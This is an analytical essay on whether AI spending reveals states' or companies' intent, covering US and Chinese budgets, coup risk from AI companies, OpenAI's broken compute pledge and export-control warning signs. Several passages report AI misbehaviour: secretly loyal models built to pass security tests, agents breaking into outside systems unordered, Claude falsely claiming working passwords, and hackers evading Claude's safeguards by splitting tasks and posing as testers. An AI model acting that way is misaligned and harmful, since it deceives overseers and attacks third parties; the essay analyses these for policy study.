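Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. American private investment in AI since 2013 is 5.7 times China's, so his claim could be true only on a narrower measure.

The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI Arms Race With China* (2025) suggests that technology leaders moved away from their earlier support for open-source AI partly because they realised that a race with China would be more profitable. The article infers this from the companies' incentives, without access to their private reasoning, so its conclusion is open to the same doubts as any other guess about intent.

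A warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to gain from it. Some people who warn about China sincerely believe what they say, as Transformer accepts, and a company that sells chips to China has an interest in saying the opposite. But if ten executives, a commission and several officials all rely on the 2017 plan and on each other, their warnings add little evidence beyond the plan itself.

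The critics are not fully independent either. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded RAND and the Georgetown centre. Sources on several sides of this argument therefore share a funder. They clearly don't agree on everything, and the shared funding is no reason to dismiss them, but it is a reason not to treat them as wholly independent of each other.

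### What the money would buy

The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Working Group for the 2027 financial year, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). That is about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received the year before. An analyst in Beijing who saw only those two numbers might conclude that the United States was preparing for war.

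Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a separate bill, and ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* shows how the Pentagon would divide it:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying drones and other unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces that are under attack | $13.5 billion |
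| Systems that work together autonomously | $4.5 billion |
| Organisation and staff | $4.3 billion |

About a quarter of the money would go on defence against other countries' drones, and another quarter on supplies. Only about 8% is specifically for systems that work together autonomously, so calling the whole sum an AI budget would be misleading. Reports also categorise the spending differently. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a larger total that covers drones and the technology to counter them.

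MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration also requested $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own. This infrastructure would be more informative about the government's aims than a private data centre of the same size, because profit would not explain it. The government could still use it for many purposes, from analysing intelligence to planning an attack.

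Congress had approved neither sum by mid-October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the administration wanted $350 billion for defence from the separate bill, while the House had proposed $60 billion, mostly for munitions and current conflicts. A Senate committee's bill included $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them through the regular budget. The request is evidence of what the Pentagon's leaders want, but the final law will be better evidence of what the country is willing to pay for.

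The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that if Congress refused the money, the department would consider giving up some of its more expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones. This is more revealing than the size of the request, because such a trade would show that the Pentagon thinks drones matter more than those weapons. It would not show whether the Pentagon wanted the drones to defend Taiwan or to threaten China.

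China publishes no comparable breakdown of its military spending on AI. The Georgetown researchers found $535.5 million in contracts over two years, but these were only a small, public part of what the PLA bought. That total can't be fairly compared with the American request for a single year, which is about a hundred times as large but is a proposal to spend mostly on hardware and supplies.

The specific projects a government requests can be useful evidence of its aims even when the totals are not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer sees a 20% chance that a government wants to coerce its neighbours. If 90% of governments with that aim would request better submarine detection, and 80% of those that want only security would too, learning of such a request should raise the observer's estimate to 22%. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second would request a library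 of deepfakes in ten languages, learning of that request should instead raise the estimate from 20% to 43%, regardless of what either project costs.

The same reasoning gives a rough ranking of purchases by both countries:

| Purchase | Ordinary explanation | Strength as evidence of a wish to coerce |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial data centres (both) | Demand for AI services | Very weak |
| Defences against drones (United States) | Protection of its own forces | Very weak |
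| Government-owned AI infrastructure (United States) | Secure computing for many agencies | Weak |
| Submarine detection (China) | Protection from American submarines | Weak |
| Attack drones in very large numbers (United States) | Deterring an invasion of Taiwan | Weak to moderate |
| Library of deepfakes (China) | Testing detection software | Moderate |
| Portable deepfake systems for Tibet (China) | Hard to find one | Strong, but for coercion at home |

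The Chinese entries reach further down the table, which gives some support to those who worry more about China. But the comparison is uneven, because the Chinese entries come from thousands of detailed requests and the American ones from a few lines in a budget. American agencies may have sought similar tools in secret, or in documents that nobody has collected in the same way.

Each country's purchases are also partly a response to the other's. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that some Chinese approaches mirror American programmes such as Replicator, an earlier plan to acquire thousands of cheap drones. The Georgetown researchers describe a cycle in which Washington and Beijing push each other to develop new technology. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations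 Bill, 2027* lists China first among the adversaries whose threat the bill takes into account. A purchase made in response to a rival's is weaker evidence of ambition than an unprovoked one, though each government can usually cite an earlier action by the other as provocation.

### What the leaders said in 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the September meeting they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". In its statement, China called the new talks an AI dialogue, according to the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune.

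A channel of this kind could prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a government that wanted to dominate would also find it useful, since it wouldn't want to start a war by mistake either. Agreeing to it is therefore weak evidence of peaceful aims.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and that of Xinhua, China's state news agency. Bessent said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control,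 but its report did not mention military decisions.

The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one describes a specific military commitment. That commitment leaves open what counts as a major action and how either country could check that the other was complying. Even if both countries kept to it, this would reveal little about their aims, because a government can leave every decision to a human commander and still use AI to threaten its neighbours.

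The two presidents also disagreed about rules. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit the United States led the world in AI and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Xi had said in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has offered to help developing countries build their own AI.

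Trump's and Xi's statements are weak evidence that Trump wants to dominate and Xi wants to share, because they fit each country's position so well. The leader in any technology has good reason to oppose rules that could slow it down, and a country in second place has good reason to call for openness, whatever either would do with a decisive lead. China's calls for sharing would be much more informative if it overtook the United States and still made them.

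On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). Earlier American rules had generally allowed Chinese companies to rent such chips abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new rules.

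Cloud companies are likely to lose some customers because of the new rules, which also put at risk what The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) calls a "fragile rapprochement". An American government interested only in sales would not have issued them. The rules are good evidence that the United States wants to keep its lead, which its officials say openly, but they do not show what it would do with that lead.

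## Can a company's resources show that it means to misuse AI or seize power?

Private companies own most American AI chips and decide how to use them, so rules that protect the American lead also protect these companies' lead. Some critics infer the companies' intentions from their resources, as governments do with rivals, and conclude that anyone who spends so much on data centres must have aims beyond winning customers. Selling AI services is an obvious reason for a company to buy chips, but its chief executive may answer to fewer people than a president does.

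### Fewer people to say no

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the main argument for worrying about whoever controls the most advanced AI. Seizing a country has always required help from soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a few people could seize power without anyone else's consent.

The paper describes three ways people might use AI to seize power. A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. The leaders of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few people in a company or government could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or hacking.

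Suppose a plot needs 20 helpers, and each has an independent 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that none of them exposes it is about 12%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only two helpers, that chance rises to 81%. The plotter has a better opportunity in the second case, but the same intent.

Capability is still a good reason for precautions. If five people could each use AI to seize power, and each had an independent 2% chance of wanting to, the chance that at least one of them wanted to would be nearly 10%. The paper recommends rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and armed forces that buy AI from several suppliers. A government could adopt all of these measures without judging any particular executive's intentions.

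Spending matters to this argument mainly because it can give a company exclusive access to new capabilities. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model the effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. Small developers can then train models that only large ones could afford before, while large developers use the same improvements to train better models. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first at the companies that spend the most.

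The faster training costs fall, the less time a company has a capability to itself. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. At that rate, a developer that spends half as much as the leader would reach the leader's present level in about seven months, and one that spends a tenth as much would need two years. A leader that meant to seize power would have to do so within that time, or use the time to stop the others from catching up.

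Secret loyalties would be much harder to spot in resource figures, because a company's chip purchases and electricity bills could look much the same with or without them. Finding secret loyalties in a model would be strong evidence of intent, since building them in is a deliberate act.

### Why Amodei lists AI companies

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about actors that have the most access to AI, start with the most political power, or have a history of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with strong AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies.

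Amodei's ranking considers conduct, such as a history of repression, as well as capabilities, such as access to AI and political power. He puts China first because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance system that it already uses. A ranking by AI resources alone would have put the United States and its largest companies ahead of China.

AI companies are on the list because they control large data centres, train the most advanced models, know best how to use them, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. They come last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Much of what a company would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. Amodei thinks a company could still use its products to brainwash its customers.

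His reason for including undemocratic countries with large data centres also applies to companies. Many of those data centres belong to foreign firms, but the local government could seize them. Even an observer who had judged the owner's intentions correctly would then have assessed the wrong actor. A company can likewise be sold, get a new chief executive, or come under government control, and its chips will work just as well under the new control.

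Amodei runs one of the companies he warns about, which makes his warning more striking, but he gave up little by publishing it. An executive who wanted power might publish the same essay to win trust. He also suggests that companies publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability, and not to use their products to manipulate public opinion in their favour. Such commitments would be better evidence if outsiders could check that companies were keeping them.

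In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said he was uncomfortable that power had become concentrated in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident". This account is convenient for someone who holds some of that power, but it is plausible, since a company can grow very fast when its product suddenly works. If he is right, the concentration of power is no evidence that anyone planned it, though people who acquire power by accident can still misuse it.

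### Is profit enough to explain the spending?

Demand for AI services explains why a company would want a lot of compute, and Pilz and colleagues give commercial reasons for wanting more than anyone else. The first company to develop a new capability may have the market to itself for a while. In fields such as algorithmic trading, where one firm gains at another's expense, even a slightly better model can be worth a lot. A leading company can also build its models into products people already use, which makes it harder for customers to leave.

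Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5 of 100 large AI developers have leaders who would seize power if they could. All 5 spend heavily on data centres, and so do 90% of the other 95. An observer who learns that one of the 100 spends heavily should then put the chance that its leaders would seize power at about 5.5%, up from 5%.

Heavy losses would do little to change this, because investors often fund years of losses in the hope of later profits. A company would look more suspicious if it turned away profitable customers and would not tell even its own board what it was doing with the chips.

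A critic could reply that profit and power are hard to separate at this scale. A company that hopes to do a large part of the world's work wants almost everyone to depend on it, and it could use that dependence to impose its will. This is a reasonable objection to treating commercial motives as harmless, but it supports the claim that the company seeks dominance more than the claim that it intends misuse, since the company might plan only to charge for its services.

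The commercial explanation also covers only why a company bought its chips, not what it may do with them later. The English East India Company was founded in 1600 to trade. An observer who inspected its first warehouses would have been right to see only a trading business, but two centuries later the company ruled much of India with its own army.

### The 20% pledge

More compute is useful for nearly every goal, so a company's total compute doesn't show what it intends. The share it devotes to safety might, because a company that cares about safety should devote a larger share to it than one that does not.

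The best-known test is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI had set up the team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company never came close to providing that much, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned.

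One of Kahn's sources said the company never explained how it would calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or just 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of it coming in the fourth year.

The promise was also worth less than it seemed, because it covered a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it would have later. Suppose that was 100 units a year, and that OpenAI's total then grew 2.5 times a year. By the fourth year it would have about 1,560 units, and the team's share would be small on every reading:

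| Reading of the pledge | Team's share of all compute, first year | Team's share, fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 1.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 units a year for three years, then 15.5 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got only about 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. That would break the pledge on the first two readings. It would fit the first year of the third reading, but OpenAI closed the team before it could receive the rest of the promised compute.

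The evidence has some weaknesses. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Sutskever lost his influence soon after Altman returned. But another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the shortage mainly resulted from the boardroom fight, it is weaker evidence of how much OpenAI valued safety when it made the promise.

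A company can close a safety team without doing less safety work. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes writes that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers from a separate team into its wider research division. Holmes still thinks critics have good reason to doubt whether the new structure will give safety enough priority. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theories about controlling future ones.

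Altman has since defended his changing commitments more generally, saying that he works in a field "where things change extremely quickly", according to The Decoder. That could explain why OpenAI gave up a four-year plan, but it is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI refused the team's requests within months of making the promise.

### What safety spending can reveal

The broken promise is good evidence about OpenAI's priorities. Suppose 80% of companies that put products ahead of safety would break such a promise, and 20% of other companies would. An observer who was 50% sure that a company puts products first should be 80% sure after it breaks the promise.

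But the same broken promise is poor evidence that a company wants to seize power. Suppose 80% of companies with that aim would break it, and 60% of companies without that aim would also break it because they are short of chips and their rivals are releasing new models. An observer who began by thinking there was a 5% chance that the company wanted to seize power should then raise that estimate to about 7%.

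A large safety budget would not be strong evidence of a company's good intentions either. Much safety research aims to make AI systems do what their controllers want, and someone planning a coup would want that too, because they could hardly rely on an AI army that might disobey. Safety research lowers the risk that a company loses control of its systems, but it does not determine how the company will use the systems it controls.

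The share of compute that goes to a safety team also leaves out other spending on safety. Amodei says that Anthropic runs classifiers, which detect and block answers that could help someone make biological weapons. For some models, these classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. He worries that companies could switch such protections off to save money.

If a company pays for classifiers that no law requires, that is some evidence that it wants to stop its customers from doing harm, though it may also be protecting its reputation. The classifiers are very little evidence of what the company's own leaders would do, because the people who run them can usually run the model without them.

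### Compute kept for internal use

Every AI developer needs a lot of compute for itself to train its next model, run experiments and test for dangerous behaviour. If exclusive access makes a coup possible, this internal compute might seem more worrying than the compute a company sells. But a company that suddenly moved half of its chips from customers to internal work might be preparing to release a better product.

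A dangerous use could also be too small to notice. Suppose a company had enough chips to run a million copies of an AI system, each able to do the work of a skilled employee. An executive who secretly took 1% of the chips could run 10,000 copies, but the share of compute kept for internal use might rise only from 40% to 41%. Outsiders would learn more from a record of who had used the chips and for what, so Amodei's suggested commitment about individuals would be more useful than a limit on internal compute.

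Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using public figures on compute to estimate what different actors can do, but those figures mostly give totals. To learn how a company divides its compute, a regulator would need something closer to two of their other proposals: requiring developers and cloud companies to report the compute used for training, and monitoring what the chips are doing without exposing private data. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on compute could leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, so a regulator that could see every company's work would also need oversight.

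Keeping a strong model off the market is just as hard to interpret. Someone planning a coup would want to keep the best model to themselves, but a cautious developer might hold back the same model because the public could misuse it. According to The Decoder, Altman warned in 2019 that it would be too dangerous to release GPT-2 in full, and a few years later he made far more capable models free to everyone. Wider release reduces exclusive access but gives more people the chance to do harm, so neither releasing a model nor withholding it is clear evidence of what a developer wants.

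### US Steel and Alcoa

American courts faced a similar problem in antitrust cases long before AI. The law forbids a company to monopolise a market, but a company can grow large by making something people want, so judges had to decide how much its size and factories could prove.

In *United States v. United States Steel Corporation* (1920), the government asked the Supreme Court to break up US Steel, which had combined many of the country's steelmakers. The Court refused by four votes to three, holding that "the law does not make mere size an offence" and that the law requires overt acts. US Steel had met with its rivals to fix prices. The majority took this as a sign of weakness, since a company with a real monopoly would not have needed its rivals' help, and noted that the meetings had ended before the government sued.

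*United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945) reached the opposite conclusion. Alcoa had over 90% of the American market for newly made aluminium ingot. It argued that it had only kept up with demand and had never driven anyone out. Judge Learned Hand answered that nothing had forced it to keep "doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field". Potential competitors found that Alcoa had already built the plants to supply the new customers. On this reasoning, building capacity ahead of demand counted as conduct, even though Alcoa used that capacity only to make aluminium.

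Alcoa's lawyers had a reasonable point. A company that expects demand to grow has to build early because plants take years to finish, and building early benefits its customers. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces antitrust law, dismissed a complaint that the chemical company DuPont had expanded to keep rivals out of the market for a white pigment. The commission accepted that DuPont's lower costs and demand forecasts could justify the new capacity.

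AI companies also build ahead of demand, and a start-up might well find that larger companies have already bought the chips and electricity it needs. But Hand's argument would be hard to use against them, because it depended on Alcoa's share of the market, and he doubted that even 60 or 64% would be enough for a monopoly. The five American companies that own the most AI compute have 71% between them, so none is close to Alcoa's position by that measure.

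Hand held that the law did not require proof of any specific intent beyond the company's deliberate acts, because "no monopolist monopolizes unconscious of what he is doing". The court could therefore act against Alcoa's monopoly without inferring a secret plan from its factories or settling why the company had wanted it. Legislators could likewise limit or supervise a dangerous concentration of power in AI companies without proving that anyone meant to abuse it, but the limits would then not be evidence of bad intentions.

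### Harm that nobody ordered

The rule in the US Steel case, that a court should look for overt acts, works best when a company's acts are its own choices. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it less certain that a company chose what was done. In 2026, companies' agents got into outside organisations' computer systems during tests without the companies intending it.

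If a company's employees broke into another organisation's computers on their manager's orders, hardly anyone would doubt that the company meant to do it. If an AI agent broke in, an investigator would also have to find out whether someone told it to or whether it pursued its goal in a way its developers had not foreseen. A break-in that nobody ordered is an accident, not misuse, however much damage it does.

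Accidents of this kind are good evidence of what the agents can do and of how poorly their developers control them. A government could reasonably demand better safeguards after a single accident. Such accidents also make deliberate misuse harder to detect, because a company that ordered an attack could blame its agent. An intrusion by an agent is therefore weaker evidence of hostile aims than an intrusion by people, but an observer should not dismiss it until someone has checked the instructions and records.

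### Warning signs among chip buyers

Chip sellers have to judge buyers' intentions from their purchases. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department published a list of warning signs that a buyer might divert advanced chips to someone who is not allowed to have them. The signs include having no record of buying such chips before the United States restricted them in October 2022, refusing to say who will use them, and being unable to show that the buyer's data centre has enough power and cooling to run them.

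The list is guidance for following existing export rules. A warning sign does not by itself forbid a sale, but the seller is expected to investigate and risks a penalty if it ignores the sign and the chips are diverted.

These signs are better evidence than the size of an order because they show whether the order fits the buyer's explanation for it. An honest cloud company might buy 10,000 chips or 100,000, but it would not normally buy chips it has no electricity to run.

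Even a good warning sign will mostly pick out honest buyers if diverters are rare. Suppose there are 10,000 buyers, of whom 20 are diverters. A sign appears in 80% of the diverters and, wrongly, in 5% of the others:

| | Diverters | Honest buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 16 | 499 |
| No sign | 4 | 9,481 |

Only 16 of the 515 flagged buyers, about 3%, are diverters. The sign is still quite informative, with a likelihood ratio of 16, compared with about 1.1 for an AI developer's heavy spending on data centres. It raises the probability that a buyer is a diverter from 0.2% to 3%, which is still low because the starting probability was so low.

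A seller that refused all 515 orders would stop 16 diverters but lose 499 honest customers. Asking all 515 buyers for more information might stop most of the diverters and lose few honest customers. A weak suspicion can justify a phone call or a site visit, but not a public accusation.

A second sign can help a lot if it is independent of the first. With the same error rates, it would appear in about 13 of the 16 flagged diverters and 25 of the 499 flagged honest buyers, so about a third of the buyers with both signs would be diverters. But a company founded last year will have no history of buying chips and probably only a minimal website, whether or not it is honest. A seller that treated those as independent signs would be too suspicious of every new firm.

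The result also depends on how common diverters are in the group the seller checks. In a group of 1,000 buyers with 100 diverters, perhaps in a city known for smuggling, the same sign would flag 80 diverters and 45 honest buyers, so 64% of the flagged buyers would be diverters. The result also changes if the seller counts chips instead of buyers. Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips comes to roughly 4% of the world total, while diverters make up only 0.2% of buyers in the example. If the sign worked equally well for large and small orders, about 40% of the chips in flagged orders would be on their way to a forbidden user, even if nearly all the flagged buyers were honest. Sellers therefore have good reason to check the largest flagged orders first.

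A seller that catches a diverter has found someone willing to break export rules, usually for money. The seller still doesn't know what the final user wanted the chips for, which might be weapons research or an ordinary chatbot. The list also doesn't cover misuse that requires no chip purchase, such as when a state-backed hacker rents access to a model.

The Commerce Department could measure how well its warning signs work by inspecting a sample of buyers, both flagged and unflagged, and counting how many diverted their purchases. Nobody can do the same for signs that an AI company means to seize power. There are only a few leading developers, and none has tried to seize power, so any error rate for those signs is a guess.

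## What evidence shows intent better than resources do?

Actors with very different aims buy the same chips, so an observer who wants to judge intent needs evidence that differs between hostile and peaceful actors and is hard to fake. Few kinds of evidence do well on both counts:

| Evidence | How hard it is to fake | How well it separates motives |
|---|---|---|
| Past conduct | Very hard | Well for similar acts, less well for others |
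| Doctrine and training | Hard | Moderately, since armies also rehearse for wars they don't want |
| Internal documents | Hard, if genuine | Very well for an order, poorly for a contingency plan |
| Public statements | Easy | Moderately for long-term aims, poorly for timing |
| Legal limits on leaders | Fairly hard | Moderately, if leaders can't get round them |
| Acceptance of inspection | Hard at the inspected site, easier elsewhere | Moderately for present use, poorly for future plans |

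These ratings are rough. Conduct is hard to fake because the actor has already acted, but it may still fit several motives. Carter and Vance, for example, drew different conclusions about Soviet aims from the invasion of Afghanistan.

Training is hard to fake because soldiers who rehearse the wrong thing will fight badly. An army that buys AI targeting software but never practises with it probably doesn't expect to rely on it soon. But practising an attack doesn't prove that an army plans to launch one, since NATO practised an attack it didn't plan to launch in its Able Archer exercise.

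Officials have less reason to lie in internal documents than in speeches, because their colleagues have to act on those documents. But governments plan for wars they do not want. Around 1930, American officers drew up War Plan Red for a war against the British Empire, and a British spy who stole it could have badly misjudged American aims. An order that named a date and specific units would have been much better evidence of intent.

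### When leaders say what they want

In *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, an article for the national security site War on the Rocks, Bick and Potter (2026) argue that American intelligence agencies should give more weight to what foreign leaders say in public. They accept that discounting such statements was often reasonable, since leaders bluff and analysts have limited time. But they think that institutions now restrain leaders less and that public statements increasingly commit leaders to the voters and elites whose support they need.

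Their main example is Russia. In the summer of 2021, Vladimir Putin published a long essay on the historical unity of Russians and Ukrainians. It worried American analysts, but they concluded that an invasion was imminent only after they obtained specific intelligence about Moscow's plans. American officials had also discounted Russian statements about the importance of preserving the Syrian government, and then failed to anticipate Russia's intervention in Syria in 2015.

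Bick and Potter also cite Chinese leaders' calls in the 2010s for self-reliance in semiconductors and AI. Many analysts dismissed these calls because they assumed that China would not accept the sacrifices involved. China then adopted sweeping industrial policies, settled for "good-enough" production standards, and made fairly advanced chips at home. The leaders had meant what they said about making chips, but a wish for self-reliance does not show what they would do with the chips.

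Leaders' statements are much less reliable about timing and tactics than about ultimate aims. Putin assured Barack Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea. Days before he invaded Ukraine, he told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that he would pull back troops. Bick and Potter therefore recommend looking for consistent patterns in how leaders describe their ultimate aims, and being suspicious of their assurances about the coming weeks.

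These examples also suffer from selection bias, because they are all cases in which leaders did roughly what they had said. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 leaders repeatedly claim a neighbour's territory and 10 of them later attack, while only 1 of 100 leaders who make no such claim attacks. A historian who studied only the 11 attacks would find that 10 followed a public warning, but would miss the 90 leaders who made claims and never attacked. Leaders who make claims are ten times as likely to attack in this example, but their chance of attacking is still only 10%. That justifies watching such a leader closely, but not concluding that war is coming.

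### Misuse found in account records

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used the tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases.

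The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. To get past Claude's safeguards, the hackers split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and pretended to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude also made mistakes that slowed them down, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

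Counting chips would not have revealed this attack. The group relied mostly on free, open-source hacking tools and on Anthropic's model. In chip ownership figures, the computing would count under Anthropic's cloud providers, and China's total would have been the same without the attack.

Account records are better evidence of misuse than resources are, because they show what someone did with the system. A single request may still be ambiguous, since an honest security tester also scans networks. But a long series of break-ins at organisations that had not hired testers leaves few innocent explanations.

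The records help less in showing who was responsible. Anthropic made the attribution itself, announcing that it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, notes that the company did not explain how it had identified the hackers or name the organisations they had targeted. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence".

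According to the technology news site The Stack, one security consultant objected that Anthropic had not given defenders a single indicator of compromise. These indicators are technical traces, such as the internet addresses an attacker used, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts this omission with a recent warning about Chinese espionage from the US government's cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had originally claimed that the attackers made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says they made thousands of requests, often several per second.

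Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details, since hackers could use them to avoid detection. But outsiders then have to take the company's word for the link to the Chinese government, and Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls on China. The evidence that someone misused Claude is much stronger than the public evidence of who sponsored them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published ten months later, attributes the campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. Even if the attribution is right, it doesn't reveal the government's motive, since fear gives a government as much reason to spy as ambition does.

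According to the same 2026 report, investigators should not judge who is behind an attack by its sophistication, because AI now lets individuals run operations that recently required a large skilled team. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage attacked more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole the software for a drone's vision system. Criminals believed to belong to ShinyHunters also used AI for large operations, but they demanded money from their victims. According to CyberScoop, Chinese undergraduates ran another operation, which produced tools for breaking into computers. The hackers' choice of victims and use of stolen data were better clues to their motives than their skill was, although a government could imitate criminals to hide its role.

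Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users differed from the rest in how they organised AI systems and tools to work together, not in their own technical skill. This evidence covers only people Anthropic caught misusing Claude. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has no account for a company to inspect, so they would not appear in it.

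### Can a strong state prove restraint?

It is much harder to find evidence that an actor will not misuse a power it does not have yet. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They are not sure that such an advantage is possible, but they worry that a rival who believed it was might start a preventive war.

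They identify two problems that make this kind of promise hard to believe. The power-shift problem is that a state's behavior now is little evidence of what it would do once it was far stronger. The United States may keep its promises today because other countries could punish it for breaking them, and that reason would disappear if they no longer could. Large sums of money might also matter much less to a country that AI had made enormously richer.

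The type-shift problem is that the state's aims may change. A president who sincerely wants restraint will leave office, and the next one may not want it. The same president may become more ambitious when dominance starts to look easy. A rival could therefore read American intentions correctly today and still have good reason to worry.

A state can try to make its promise believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest use four types from Quek's work on signalling:

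| Type of cost | When the state pays | Does breaking the promise cost extra? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does then | No |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | Yes |
| Reducible | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps the promise | Yes |

### Why paying up front fails

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to attack the United States before it gains a decisive advantage. Each side would lose 20 in a war now. An aggressive United States would gain 100 by using its advantage to dominate the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing from doing so. The numbers are invented, but the structure follows Patell and Guest's model.

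The United States now spends 15 on a gesture of peace, which it will never get back. If the gesture prevents the war, it saves the United States 20, whether the country is restrained or aggressive, but an aggressive United States later gains another 100. Raising the price does not help. At 50, a restrained state would rather face the war, but an aggressive one would still pay, because avoiding the war is worth 120 to it.

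The gesture cannot show restraint, because a greedy state gains more from its rival's trust than a peaceful one does, and so has more reason to make the same expensive display. The tanks in the earlier example did reveal greed, because only a greedy state thought them worth the price.

Instalment costs fail for the same reason. The United States might promise to spend a fixed amount every year on making its AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty. If it has to pay whether or not it attacks, the payments give it no reason to hold back.

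### Costs that restraint can recover

Now suppose the United States puts assets worth 120 in escrow with an independent third party. It gets them back if it keeps its promise and loses them if it uses its advantage against the rival. An aggressive United States would gain 100 from domination but lose 120, so it would do better to keep the promise. A restrained one would get everything back.

The rival still can't tell from the deposit which kind of state it faces, since both kinds would make one to avoid a war. But it has less need to know, because the deposit gives even an aggressive United States a reason to behave.

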